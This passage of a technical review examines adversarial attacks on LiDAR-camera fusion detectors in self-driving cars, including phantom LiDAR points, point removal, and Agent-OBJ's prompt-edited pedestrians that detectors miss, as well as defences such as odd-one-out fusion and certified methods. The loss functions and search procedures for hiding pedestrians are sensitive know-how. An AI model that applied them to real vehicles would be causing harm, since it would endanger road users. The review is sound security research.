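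To create a phantom, they copied the LiDAR points of a recorded vehicle and placed them 15 to 20 metres ahead of the moving car. The phantom either kept its position relative to the car or stayed at a fixed place on the road. They simulated the scanner's rays to remove false points behind real surfaces and real points behind false ones. This makes the phantoms more realistic, but it excludes most positions behind a real car. The frustum attack exploits those positions, and Hallyburton and colleagues had placed false points there with real equipment.

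To hide a vehicle, they removed LiDAR points from a horizontal sector centred on it. They removed 100% of the points in a sector 20 degrees wide and 90% in one 60 degrees wide, because an attack removes a smaller share of points when it covers a wider sector. These percentages came from an earlier study with real equipment.

LoGoNet is the only one of the nine detectors that uses a camera. It performs feature-level fusion twice, first adding image features to the LiDAR features across the whole scene, then dividing each candidate box into a grid and collecting image features for each part of the grid. The table compares LoGoNet with the four LiDAR-only detectors that use a single sweep. The attack columns show the ASR, so lower values are better. The phantoms in the table contain 500 to 1,000 points, the largest number in the benchmark.

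| Detector | mAP, clean data | Phantom moves with the car | Phantom fixed on the road | Points removed, 20° | Points removed, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.7 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| CenterFormer | 69.9 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| DSVT | 74.0 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| PHiM | 68.7 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 68.6 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

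Camera input did not consistently protect LoGoNet against phantoms. LoGoNet detected 37% of the phantoms fixed on the road as real objects, slightly more than CenterPoint and the same share as DSVT. When the phantom moved with the car, LoGoNet did better than most of the other models, but CenterPoint, which uses no camera, did better still.

These results look very different from Hallyburton and colleagues' first experiment, in which three fusion models reported fewer than 5% of phantoms on an empty road. The phantoms in the table have more points, but that can't fully explain the difference, because LoGoNet still accepted 20% of the fixed phantoms with only 100 to 200 points. The role of the image probably matters more. Frustum PointNet searches a region only after the image detector has found an object there. LoGoNet uses the image to enrich its LiDAR features, and Zhang and colleagues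 note that it does not explicitly check whether the two sensors agree. If the false points produce strong enough LiDAR features, the lack of a car in the image may not lower the score enough for LoGoNet to reject them.

Under the widest removal attack, LoGoNet missed the fewest vehicles, 68% compared with 77% for CenterPoint. That attack leaves about a tenth of the points, so a car that normally returns 300 points still returns about 30, and the image may help LoGoNet use them. But DSVT's miss rate was only 3 percentage points higher than LoGoNet's, so the camera's contribution could be small.

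When the attack removed every LiDAR point in a 20-degree sector, LoGoNet missed essentially every target, even though each one was still in the camera image. LoGoNet collects its detailed image features inside candidate boxes. A car without LiDAR points is unlikely to produce a candidate box, and without one the network can't use the car's detailed image features.

### What else differs between LoGoNet and CenterPoint

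These detectors differ in their LiDAR networks as well as in whether they use a camera. CenterPoint, CenterFormer, DSVT and PHiM all work without a camera, and their results in the table still differ by up to 18 percentage points. LoGoNet's differences from CenterPoint, 5 points for fixed phantoms and 9 for the widest removal, are well within that range. A fair test of the camera's effect would compare LoGoNet with and without its image branch.

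*ATLAS* does make this kind of comparison for past LiDAR sweeps, testing a single-sweep version of CenterPoint against one that combines four successive sweeps. Under the widest removal, the four-sweep version had an ASR of 0.59, compared with 0.77 for the single-sweep version, a larger improvement than LoGoNet's. For phantoms fixed on the road, using four sweeps raised the ASR from 0.32 to 0.45. Past sweeps helped CenterPoint detect a vehicle whose points had disappeared, but after several attacked frames, they also contained the phantom.

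The definition of success also affects the results. *ATLAS* counts a phantom as a successful attack only if a predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the phantom's box, and it counts a real vehicle as hidden if no predicted box reaches 0.7 with that vehicle's box. In the earlier example, a car-sized box 40 centimetres too far to one side had an IoU of 0.67. If a detector drew such a box around a phantom, *ATLAS* would record a failed attack, although the self-driving car would probably brake. If it drew the same box around a real vehicle, *ATLAS* would record the vehicle as hidden, although the detector had found it.

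The rule therefore makes phantom attacks look weaker than they are and removal attacks look stronger. It could also distort the comparison between detectors. A detector that places its boxes more accurately will pass the 0.7 limit more often, for both phantoms and real vehicles, and so appear more vulnerable to phantoms and more robust to removal. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern across all nine detectors, where those with higher scores on clean data tended to resist removal better and phantoms worse. LoGoNet's removal results could partly reflect better-placed boxes rather than an ability to detect vehicles that the others missed.

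Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how engineers train these detectors. Engineers often add training examples by copying the LiDAR points of cars from one scene into another, without checking whether a real scanner could have recorded the result. A spoofed phantom is almost identical to a pasted car, so a detector that learns well from such scenes also learns to accept phantoms. This explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it by training a detector without pasted cars. The practice could be particularly harmful in a fusion model. If engineers paste the cars into the point clouds but not into the photographs, the model learns that a car can be real even when the camera doesn't show it.

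All the attacks in *ATLAS* are simulated, and Zhang and colleagues say that tests with real spoofing equipment are still needed to confirm the detectors' ranking.

### When the LiDAR itself fails

LiDAR points can also disappear without an attacker. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu, Tao and colleagues show a white car and a black car side by side on a rainy day. The white car has a normal number of LiDAR points, but the black car has almost none because its wet, dark surface reflected too little light back to the scanner. They simulated this and several other faults on nuScenes and Waymo Open. *Unity is Strength* (2024) tests deliberate attacks instead, benchmarking seven fusion models and five single-sensor models against five kinds of LiDAR attack and six kinds of camera attack.

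To simulate the fault with the black car, Yu and colleagues gave each object a 50% chance of losing all its LiDAR points and left the camera images unchanged. In a separate test, they kept only the LiDAR points in a 120-degree sector at the front, as if the car had a forward-facing scanner, while the cameras still covered all 360 degrees. The table shows each detector's nuScenes mAP in percent and, in brackets, the share of its clean score that it kept.

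| Detector | Clean data | Half of the objects lose their LiDAR points | LiDAR covers 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (LiDAR only) | 56.8 | 28.4 (50%) | 15.6 (27%) |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 21.3 (45%) | 13.3 (28%) |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 34.0 (56%) | 17.6 (29%) |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 34.6 (52%) | 20.3 (30%) |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 67.9 | 39.2 (58%) | 21.1 (31%) |

In the first test, a detector that missed every object without LiDAR points and found the others as usual would keep roughly half of its score. CenterPoint kept about half. The fusion models kept between 45% and 58%, so the camera recovered few or none of the objects without points. BEVFusion-PKU kept the most, which fits its design, because its image features reach grid cells without LiDAR points. On Waymo Open, where Yu and colleagues did not test BEVFusion-PKU, the other three fusion models and CenterPoint kept between 48%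 and 50%.

The test with a 120-degree scanner, which covers a third of the circle, gave a similar result. No detector kept more than a third of its score. The fusion models found very few objects in the rest of the circle, although five more cameras were still recording there.

PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion all scored zero when they received no LiDAR points. DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scored 34.9 on the same scenes. Yu and colleagues argue that when one sensor fails, a fusion model should do at least as well as a detector built for the other sensor alone. These three models did not meet that standard. Decision-level fusion that accepts an object if either detector finds it would have kept the camera detector's results.

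The zeros arise partly because the three models have little or no way to produce a box from the image without LiDAR points. Their ordinary training data also did not require them to work without LiDAR. Yu and colleagues found that additional training on faulty data helped moderately, but scores remained far below those on clean data.

Missing images affected the models very differently. When Yu and colleagues removed every camera except the front one, TransFusion's score fell only from 66.9 to 64.4, but MVX-Net's fell from 61.0 to 17.5, far below what CenterPoint achieves with no camera. MVX-Net thus fails if it loses either sensor. Yang and colleagues' attack exploited its dependence on LiDAR, and an attacker who found the camera easier to reach could try to exploit its dependence on images.

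## A generated pedestrian that fusion detectors miss

In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) generated pedestrian-like 3D objects from text prompts and kept editing the prompts to make both a camera detector and a fusion detector miss the pedestrian. Most attacks with solid objects need the detector's parameters, but this one used only the detectors' output boxes and confidence scores as feedback. It also didn't require the laser that an attacker needs to inject false LiDAR points.

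The fusion detector missed the optimised pedestrians in 96% of trials and the camera detector in 68%. This gap is poor evidence that fusion is the weaker design, because the test was harder for the fusion detector from the start and some of the published figures contradict each other.

### Editing a pedestrian with words

The idea came from an attack on LiDAR-only detectors. In *OBJVanish*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered simulated pedestrians in several ways and found that giving them things to carry affected detection most. They then used a detector's gradients to choose the words of a prompt describing what the pedestrian carries and how.

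Agent-OBJ does without gradients. For each scene, it repeats the following cycle:

1. A fixed prompt asks for a standing person, a second prompt describes the shape (a bag in one hand, for example), and a third describes the appearance.
2. Image generators turn these prompts into four matching pictures of the person, from the front, the back and both sides.
3. *LGM* (2024), a network that builds a 3D object in about five seconds, converts the pictures into a cloud of small, soft, coloured blobs.
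4. Software draws this object into the recorded photograph and simulates the LiDAR points it would return.
5. Both detectors process the edited scene four times, with the pedestrian facing a different way each time.
6. A language model, Qwen2.5, reads the recent prompts and scores and proposes one edit. It can add, replace or remove a phrase, choosing from about 30 phrases for shape and 30 for appearance. If the edit improves the attack it stays, and otherwise the search goes back to the previous prompts.

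Running one detector on one view counts as one query, so testing each pedestrian takes eight. The limit of 800 queries per scene allows 100 pedestrians, the original and 99 edited ones. That is very few for this kind of search, since the genetic algorithm that Cao and colleagues tried on their traffic cone had succeeded in only 9% of scenes after testing 2,000 shapes in each. Agent-OBJ can work with 100 because it chooses among a few dozen meaningful phrases instead of moving individual points on a surface, but it can find only pedestrians that the generator can build from those phrases.

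The attacker doesn't need to know how the detectors work, but does need copies of them to run on hundreds of edited recordings. They wouldn't get that access from a car on the road.

### What the search minimises

For each detector and each direction, the score s is the highest confidence among boxes that have an IoU above 0.5 with the inserted pedestrian. If there is no such box, s is zero. The search minimises

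L = average over directions of [ max(s_cam − θ_cam, 0) + max(s_fus − θ_fus, 0) ] + 0.1 · L_nat + 0.1 · L_view

where θ is each detector's confidence threshold. Once a score drops below its threshold, lowering it further gains nothing, so the search can concentrate on the other detector.

L_nat keeps the object looking like a pedestrian in LiDAR data. It sums two differences, one between the object's dimensions and those of an average pedestrian, and one between its point cloud and that of the most similar of 71,073 real pedestrians in nuScenes.

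L_view is the standard deviation of the bracketed attack loss across the four directions. In an invented example, one pedestrian has a loss of 0.4 from the front and 0 from the other three directions, while another has a loss of 0.1 from all four. Both average 0.1, but the viewpoint term adds 0.017 to the first and nothing to the second. The search therefore ranks the second higher, even though at least one detector still detects it from each direction, while both detectors miss the first from three directions.

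### One pedestrian against two detectors

Li, Du and colleagues ran the search on 50 annotated nuScenes frames, five from each of ten scenes, with the pedestrian 5 to 15 metres ahead. The camera detector, YOLOv10x, outputs 2D boxes in the image. The fusion detector is MambaFusion, from *Height-Fidelity Dense Global Fusion for Multi-modal 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). It fuses LiDAR and camera features twice, once in the image plane and once on a bird's-eye-view grid, and outputs 3D boxes.

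| What the search optimised against | Camera detector misses | Fusion detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary generated pedestrian) | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Nothing (random edits, same budget) | 14.1% | 35% | 13.9% |
| Camera detector only | 78% | 23% | 20.3% |
| Fusion detector only | 15% | 87% | 13.7% |
| Both detectors | 68% | 96% | 64% |

Optimising against the camera detector barely affected the fusion detector, which missed 23% of the resulting pedestrians compared with 20% of ordinary ones. Random edits affected it more. The optimisation probably had little effect because MambaFusion gets most of its information from the LiDAR. When Wang, Gao and colleagues removed all cameras except the front one, its mAP on nuScenes fell only from 72.7 to 67.9.

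This result is consistent with the rooftop attack on MMF, where the image was easier to attack. There the optimiser worked through MMF's own image branch and could set thousands of colours. Here the search found clothes and colours that fooled YOLOv10x, a separate network, and they may not fool MambaFusion's image features too.

The run against both detectors hid more pedestrians from MambaFusion (96%) than the run against MambaFusion alone (87%). Adding a second detector shouldn't make MambaFusion easier to fool, so the search against MambaFusion alone evidently stopped well short of the best pedestrian it could have found. Differences of several percentage points between runs may therefore mean little.

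### Did the two detectors fail independently?

Both detectors missed the pedestrian in a reported 64% of trials, close to the 65% (0.68 × 0.96) expected if their failures were independent. This is only weak evidence of independence, because the fusion detector found the pedestrian in just 4% of trials, so the joint rate had to lie between 64% and 68% however the failures were related. At 64%, the lowest possible value, at least one detector missed the pedestrian in every trial.

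The table also shows how much a separate camera detector helps. A car that brakes if either detector reports a pedestrian would miss 13.7% of the pedestrians optimised to fool only MambaFusion, compared with 87% for a car relying on MambaFusion alone. For pedestrians optimised to fool both detectors, the figures are 64% and 96%. Even then, the second detector helps more than it did for Apollo, whose two detectors both missed the optimised objects in over 90% of scenes. However, Apollo's attackers had the models' parameters, whereas Li, Du and colleagues did not use any.

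### What each part of the search contributes

Li, Du and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. The third column shows the distance from real pedestrians, which is 0.08 for an ordinary generated pedestrian, and the last column shows the variation between directions.

| Version | Both detectors miss | Distance from real pedestrians | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.0% | 0.12 | 5.3 |
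| No naturalness term | 80.4% | 0.36 | 16.8 |
| No joint objective | 40.8% | 0.11 | 9.4 |
| No editing of appearance | 38.4% | 0.15 | 8.2 |
| No viewpoint term | 30.5% | 0.14 | 8.3 |

As expected, the naturalness term makes the pedestrian more ordinary and the attack weaker. However, the distance in the table is part of what the search minimises, and it covers only the point cloud, so it doesn't measure whether the clothes look normal to a person. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, surveyed people about their cone.

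It is harder to understand why removing the viewpoint term cuts the success rate by more than half. Li, Du and colleagues say that without it the search settles on pedestrians that happen to work from one direction. But the attack loss already averages over all four directions. The viewpoint term also has a weight of only 0.1 and can even favour the weaker of two attacks, as in the example above.

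The language model mainly makes the search faster. A greedy search, which always takes the edit that improves the score most, had a joint success rate of 37.0% after 400 queries, compared with 45.9% for the language model. After 800 queries, the rates were closer, at 61.2% for the greedy search and 64.0% for the language model. Most of the attack's strength therefore seems to come from the generator and the feedback from the detectors.

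### When a detected pedestrian counts as missed

Both detectors need an IoU above 0.5 for a successful detection, but the fusion detector's is measured in 3D and the camera detector's in the image, which makes the rule stricter for the fusion detector. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 70 centimetres square when seen from above, and a detector draws a box of the right size 15 centimetres too far to the right and 15 centimetres too far away. The 3D IoU is 0.45, so the pedestrian counts as missed. In the image, only the sideways error matters, so the IoU is about 0.65 and the pedestrian counts as found. This may partly explain why the fusion detector missed 20% of ordinary generated pedestrians and the camera detector only 5%.

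nuScenes would accept that 3D box at all four of its distance limits. *ST3D++* (2021) shows how severe the overlap rule can be. A LiDAR-only detector trained and tested on nuScenes had an average precision of just 18.9% for pedestrians at an IoU of 0.5. That figure includes distant pedestrians, who are much harder to box accurately than those in Agent-OBJ.

The search can also exploit the rule. If a carried object makes the pedestrian's true box twice as wide, a detector that draws a perfect box around the person alone has an IoU of exactly 0.5, which isn't enough. Assuming the method measures size in metres, the extra 70 centimetres add only 0.07 to the loss. If the fusion detector's score was 0.2 above its threshold from every direction, the search saves 0.2 by making those boxes count as misses. The car would still have braked for the person. (The camera detector has this problem only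 when the object sticks out sideways in the image.)

Li, Du and colleagues don't separate pedestrians that the detector missed from those it gave badly fitting boxes, so it is unclear how much of the 96% would have been dangerous. *OBJVanish* more strictly counted a pedestrian as hidden only if there was no box or the IoU was below 0.1. Its optimised pedestrians still escaped PointRCNN, a LiDAR-only detector, in 94.6% of simulated trials. Generated pedestrians can therefore disappear from a LiDAR detector, and the 96% is unlikely to be due only to the overlap rule.

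That comparison also weakens the case against fusion. Agent-OBJ includes no LiDAR-only detector, and its 96% miss rate with a camera is close to the other study's 94.6% without one. The two studies used different simulators and detectors, so they can't show whether the camera helped.

### Other detectors and another dataset

Li, Du and colleagues tested the same pedestrians on other detectors without optimising them again.

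| Test | Camera detector misses | Fusion detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detectors | 68.0% | 96.0% | 64.0% |
| Camera detector replaced by DINO | 57.6% | 96.0% | 53.7% |
| Fusion detector replaced by BEVFusion-PKU | 68.0% | 98.7% | 66.2% |
| KITTI scenes | 62.6% | 90.8% | 58.9% |

The pedestrians fooled BEVFusion-PKU slightly more often than the model they were made for, which would be unusual for an attack that exploits one network's weaknesses. BEVFusion-PKU may already miss many ordinary generated pedestrians, but Li, Du and colleagues don't report results for unoptimised pedestrians in any of the transfer tests. Such a baseline can change the conclusion. When Cheng, Zhang and colleagues moved their rooftop objects from KITTI to simulated data, a plain sphere impaired three of the five detectors as much as the optimised objects did.

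A baseline without the attack is even more important for KITTI, because detectors often do badly on data from an unfamiliar scanner. In *ST3D++*, a LiDAR-only detector trained on nuScenes had an average precision of 34.6% for KITTI pedestrians without any attack, and even one trained on KITTI reached only 41.3%. Li, Du and colleagues say the KITTI result confirms that their attack exploits the coupling between the two sensors. They didn't test this directly, for example by putting the altered pedestrian into only one sensor's data, as Cui and colleagues did with their traffic cone.

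### Comparison with earlier attacks

| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Camera detector misses | Fusion detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four image attacks | white-box | 57% to 71% | not applicable | not applicable |
| AdvPC (changes LiDAR points) | white-box | not applicable | 67.3% | not applicable |
| ScAR (changes LiDAR points) | white-box | 12.5% | 49.8% | 16.3% |
| Cao and colleagues' printed obstacle | white-box | 18.6% | 44.2% | 20.9% |
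| Frustum attack | black-box | not reported | 87.3% | 26.1% |
| Agent-OBJ | black-box | 68.0% | 96.0% | 64.0% |

Li, Du and colleagues warn that these attacks make different assumptions and aren't directly comparable. A more basic problem is that the table's joint rates for ScAR and the printed obstacle exceed their camera rates. This can't be right, because whenever both detectors miss a pedestrian, the camera detector has missed it. The frustum attack also doesn't change the image, so it is hard to see how the camera detector could have missed the target in at least 26.1% of trials.

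The transfer results contain a smaller error of the same kind. With miss rates of 68.0% and 98.7%, both detectors must fail at the same time in at least 66.7% of cases, but the reported figure for BEVFusion-PKU is 66.2%. Averaging over repeated runs can't produce any of these impossible values. The ranking in the table is therefore unreliable, although the main figures for Agent-OBJ are mathematically possible.

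### From an edited recording to a person on the street

Nobody has built a physical version of Agent-OBJ's pedestrians. The simulation tests each one at a single distance and from the same four directions the generator uses to construct it, so the results don't show whether detectors would also miss it from angles in between or as the car approaches.

The LiDAR simulation may also make the pedestrians too easy to miss. Detectors on nuScenes often merge several sweeps to get a denser point cloud. Caesar and colleagues raised one LiDAR detector's mAP from 21.9% to 28.8% by merging ten sweeps instead of using one. Li, Du and colleagues don't say whether they added the pedestrian to every sweep. If they added it only to the latest, a detector that merges ten would receive about a tenth of the usual number of points from the pedestrian, and would probably miss more pedestrians of every kind.

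The LiDAR half of the attack has some physical evidence behind it. Li, Wang and colleagues had volunteers carry ordinary objects towards a parked vehicle with a 128-beam LiDAR, and six LiDAR-only detectors missed the person carrying the optimised combination in 82% to 91% of trials. But in a separate comparison of prompts, randomly chosen ones had an average success rate of 71%, compared with 88% for optimised ones. Much of the effect may come from carrying something bulky, which pedestrians do every day.

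## Defences built into fusion models

Adversarial training made MMF much more robust to an object on a car's roof, but a model trained on one kind of attack may fail against another. Fusion models allow a different defence: because the inputs describe the same scene, the model can give less weight to an input that doesn't fit the others.

### Finding the input that disagrees

Karren Yang, Wan-Yi Lin and colleagues took this approach in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. For driving scenes, their model takes a photograph, a depth map made from LiDAR points, and a second depth map computed from a pair of stereo cameras. A separate network extracts features from each input. The model then combines these features, which makes it a feature-level fusion model, and outputs 2D boxes in the image.

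They start with a model trained on clean data and add an "odd-one-out" network. It receives all three sets of features and outputs four probabilities, one for an attack on each input and one for no attack. Its training loss is

L_odd = − log o₄(z₁, z₂, z₃) − Σᵢ log oᵢ(zᵢ\*, the other two inputs' features)

Here zᵢ stands for the clean features of input i, zᵢ\* for its features under attack, and o for the network's probabilities. Every training scene appears once clean and once with each input attacked, and the loss is low when the network gives the correct case a high probability.

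A new fusion layer then uses these probabilities as weights:

z_out = o₁·e₁(z₂, z₃) + o₂·e₂(z₁, z₃) + o₃·e₃(z₁, z₂) + o₄·e₄(z₁, z₂, z₃)

Each e is a small network that combines the features in its brackets. If the odd-one-out network assigns a 95% probability to an attack on the camera image, 95% of the weight goes to e₁, which doesn't receive the image's features.

Yang, Lin and colleagues compute the training attacks against the complete model, including the odd-one-out network. They train only the roughly 7 million new parameters and leave the 201 million in the feature networks unchanged.

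In the KITTI test, the attacker could slightly change every pixel of one input and knew exactly how the defence worked. The table gives average precision for cars at KITTI's moderate difficulty level. Gated fusion is an earlier defence that learns how much of each input's features to let through.

| Model | Clean data | Photograph attacked | LiDAR depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
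| Ordinary fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| LEL, trained on attacks | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Gated fusion, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Model without the attacked input | not applicable | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

Ordinary fusion failed almost completely when only one of its three inputs was attacked. The odd-one-out model lost about 3 points on clean data and at most another 5.5 under attack. Its odd-one-out network identified the correct case in 93% to 98% of tests.

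The bottom row helps explain why the defence worked so well. A model that never receives the photograph still scores 90.4, so ignoring the photograph lowers performance very little. The inputs overlapped less in another experiment, which tested action recognition from video frames, motion and sound. When the attacker changed the video frames, the defended model's accuracy fell from 31.4% to 16.8%, while that of ordinary fusion fell to zero.

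Camera and LiDAR are much less interchangeable in 3D detection. The camera-only version of Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion, for example, has half the full model's mAP. Even if a defence always identified the attacked sensor and ignored it completely, an attack on the LiDAR would still halve the mAP, because the model would have to rely on the camera alone.

The attacks in the KITTI test also ran for only ten optimisation steps, and longer ones might do more damage.

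### Two sensors, or one object in every input

The method probably wouldn't work as well with just one camera and one LiDAR. Yang, Lin and colleagues tested a version of the odd-one-out network that receives only the differences between the inputs' boxes and confidence scores. With three inputs, it still identified the correct case in 87% to 94% of the KITTI tests, because the two clean inputs agree. Two inputs would give it only one difference, which doesn't show which input is wrong.

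The full network receives features, so it might learn to recognise those that clean data rarely produce. But it would then be checking each sensor separately, and an attacker who knows the network can optimise the attack to look normal. Yang, Lin and colleagues limit their method to three or more inputs.

Stereo cameras provide a third input without a new kind of sensor, but that input isn't independent of the photograph because both come from the car's cameras. The KITTI test changes the photograph and leaves the stereo depth map intact. Blur that affects both cameras would probably damage both the photograph and the depth map. A flat printed patch might leave the stereo depth correct, since stereo matching depends on where a pattern appears in the two images, not on what it shows.

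A solid adversarial object is harder to defend against. The printed traffic cone that fooled Apollo would have the same shape and position in the photograph and both depth maps because it is really there, so the network would have no mismatch to detect. If an attacker changed two inputs consistently and left the third alone, the network might even reject the clean one, because each attack in its training changed only one input. Yang, Lin and colleagues leave physical attacks and attacks on several inputs to future work.

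### Defences with a proven limit

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. The proof therefore holds even if attackers know the defence, and it can cover attacks on both sensors at once, but the limits are narrow.

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker can change only a limited number of pixels in a photograph and a depth map. The method picks a small random sample of pixels from each input, runs the network on them, and repeats this 100 times. It then returns the most common answer.

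Changed pixels can affect a vote only if they are in its sample. Let q be the probability that a sample contains none of them. At worst, every other vote switches from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2(1 − q). The answer is therefore safe if

p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − q)

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the leading answer and the runner-up. (The full theorem adds small corrections for rounding and for estimating the shares from a limited number of votes.)

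In the driving experiment, each input has 465,750 pixels, and each vote uses 9,000 from the photograph and 1,000 from the depth map. If an attacker changes ten pixels in each input, q is about 0.81, so the leading answer needs a margin of 39 percentage points to be certified. At about 32 changed pixels in each, q falls to one half, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough. A one-metre patch 10 metres away covers about 5,000 pixels in a KITTI photograph, far more than the method can certify.

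Wang, Fu and colleagues show that when an attacker can change one input more than another, it helps to sample fewer pixels from that input. They tested the method on marking which pixels show drivable road and on recognising emotions from video and sound, but not on 3D detection. Processing ten frames a second with it would take 1,000 network runs a second.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certify 3D detectors against a different kind of change, in which the car ahead turns or moves closer or farther away. They add random noise to the image and the LiDAR points, run the detector many times, and use the median confidence score. If a change moves the image by a distance M_x and the points by M_p, the new median can't be lower than this percentile of the old scores:

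Φ( −√( M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p² ) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ_x and σ_p are the amounts of noise in the two inputs. For example, when the square root equals 1, the result is the 16th percentile. So if 84% of the noisy runs scored at least 0.8 before the change, the median would stay at 0.8 or higher after it.

Turning a car by 30 degrees changes far too many pixels for one such bound. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the turn into steps of a tenth of a degree, calculate a bound for each step and take the lowest. The proof assumes that the data change smoothly enough within each step. They checked this assumption on sample images but did not prove it.

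The tests covered four detectors in the CARLA simulator, using 62 scenes for turning and 62 for distance. The table shows the certified share of scenes in which the detector keeps a confidence score above 0.8 ("score") or draws a box with an IoU above 0.5 ("box").

| Detector | Sensors | Turn up to 20°: score / box | Turn up to 30°: score / box | Distance 10 to 15 m: score / box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
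| MonoCon | camera | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 27% / 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | both, decision-level | 50% / 69% | 50% / 53% | 61% / 48% |
| FocalsConv | both, feature-level | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The table only partly supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion that current fusion models are more robust than single-sensor models. The fusion model CLOCs has the best results when the distance changes, and it is the only detector with certified scores and boxes in all three tests. But for turns of up to 20 degrees, LiDAR-only SECOND has more certified boxes than CLOCs, and camera-only MonoCon has more certified scores. FocalsConv, which also uses both sensors, has no certified results over the full distance range.

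The 0.8 threshold also penalises SECOND heavily. With noise added, its score fell below 0.8 in every turning scene, but its boxes remained accurate up to 20 degrees. A lower threshold might change the ranking.

CLOCs probably beats SECOND because the camera's boxes raise the scores of weak LiDAR candidates. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that its image detector proposes objects that the LiDAR detector ignores, but CLOCs can't add objects that way.

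The added noise also made CLOCs less robust to smaller turns. Without it, CLOCs kept its score above 0.8 in every scene for turns of up to 20 degrees, but in only 3% of scenes for turns of up to 30 degrees. With the noise, it did so in 50% of scenes for both ranges.

COMMIT can't realistically certify a detector against adversarial objects. One number describes a turn, so a few hundred steps cover the whole range. But 486 adjustable numbers set the shape of the rooftop object that fooled MMF, and ten steps for each would give 10⁴⁸⁶ combinations. The images in the experiment were also only 64 by 87 pixels.

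### Checks outside the detector

Engineers can also leave the fusion model unchanged and check its data or output separately. Khan and colleagues name the lack of defences based on consistency between sensors as one of the main gaps in this research.

**Agreement between sensors.** The simplest check looks for objects that only one sensor reports. It should detect a phantom that LiDAR spoofing creates on an empty road, or a car that a printed patch hides from the camera alone, but it doesn't show which sensor is right. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of attacks that use mirrors to fool LiDAR, points out that cameras often miss real obstacles in low light. A check that rejects whatever the camera can't confirm would discard those obstacles.

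The same study recommends adding a thermal camera, because the spot where a phantom appears is no warmer than its surroundings. The thermal camera worked in both of the study's scenarios and, unlike a stricter comparison of the original two sensors, adds independent evidence.

False LiDAR points in line with a real car can pass a check that the camera and LiDAR agree, and so can matching fakes in both sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* simulated the second case by inserting a picture of a car or pedestrian into KITTI photographs and adding matching LiDAR points. The detector reported the phantom in 342 of 400 scenes. The experiment didn't test false LiDAR points alone, so it doesn't show how much the fake picture contributed. But because the fakes matched, a check for disagreement between the sensors would have found little. Such a check also can't catch the printed cone used against Apollo,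 because neither the camera detector nor the LiDAR detector reported it.

Delayed data can also be hard to detect. PhyScout, which checks for conflicts between sensors, can identify crude spoofing, but Shahriar and colleagues argue that small timestamp changes produce no obvious conflict. They designed their own detector to address this weakness.

Checking detections against earlier frames should catch a phantom car that suddenly appears 6 metres ahead on an empty road, because a real car wouldn't appear that way. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) cites several defences of this kind, including ADoPT, which checks whether individual LiDAR points are consistent over time. PercepGuard checks whether an object moves as its class should, so it could flag a "pedestrian" that moves like a car.

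An attacker can defeat such checks by moving a phantom smoothly, as Hallyburton and colleagues did against a standard tracker. Replayed LiDAR sweeps also contain plausible motion, because they are real recordings. If the detector has missed an object from the start, earlier frames contain no detection that could reveal the error.

**Physical plausibility.** A solid object blocks laser pulses and leaves an empty "shadow" behind it in the point cloud. For a scanner 1.7 metres above the road, a half-metre-high box 20 metres away hides about 8 metres of road. *Navigating Threats* cites two defences that use these shadows, one to find phantom objects and one to find hidden ones. A phantom made of scattered points may have no proper shadow, because most pulses still reach the road behind it. If an attacker removes a real car's points, the shadow remains with nothing in front of it.

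This check should also help against false points placed behind a real car, where the LiDAR normally can't measure anything. But pulses can pass through windows, so a practical check has to tolerate a few points there, and some of these attacks need fewer than 20. A dense phantom is harder to catch because false points that replace the real returns along their rays create their own shadow. The check can't flag a rooftop object, a printed cone or a delayed sweep, because all produce real shadows.

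### Recent defences and adaptive attackers

Several defences from 2025 and 2026 make fusion models tolerate a faulty sensor. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes a LiDAR-camera model that estimates how reliable each sensor is and gives unreliable image features less weight. On clean data, its accuracy was close to that of a strong fusion baseline. When a sensor failed, its accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the baseline. The model was tested on labelling every LiDAR point and separating individual objects, not on drawing 3D boxes.

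Grace-BEV, a 3D detector from *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), also adjusts its fusion when an input is missing or unreliable. Half of its training examples contain both camera and LiDAR data, a quarter contain only camera data, and a quarter contain only LiDAR data. This could fix one weakness of TransFusion and MVX-Net, which detected nothing without LiDAR points.

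These designs address faults, which don't adapt to the defence, but an attacker can optimise an image so that the model misses a car and still rates the camera as reliable. Good results with broken sensors are therefore weak evidence of security, as the tests of MaxSSN training on AVOD showed. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists one recent defence designed for attacks on fusion detectors, El-Fatyany's method, which filters the inputs and was tested on nuScenes and KITTI.

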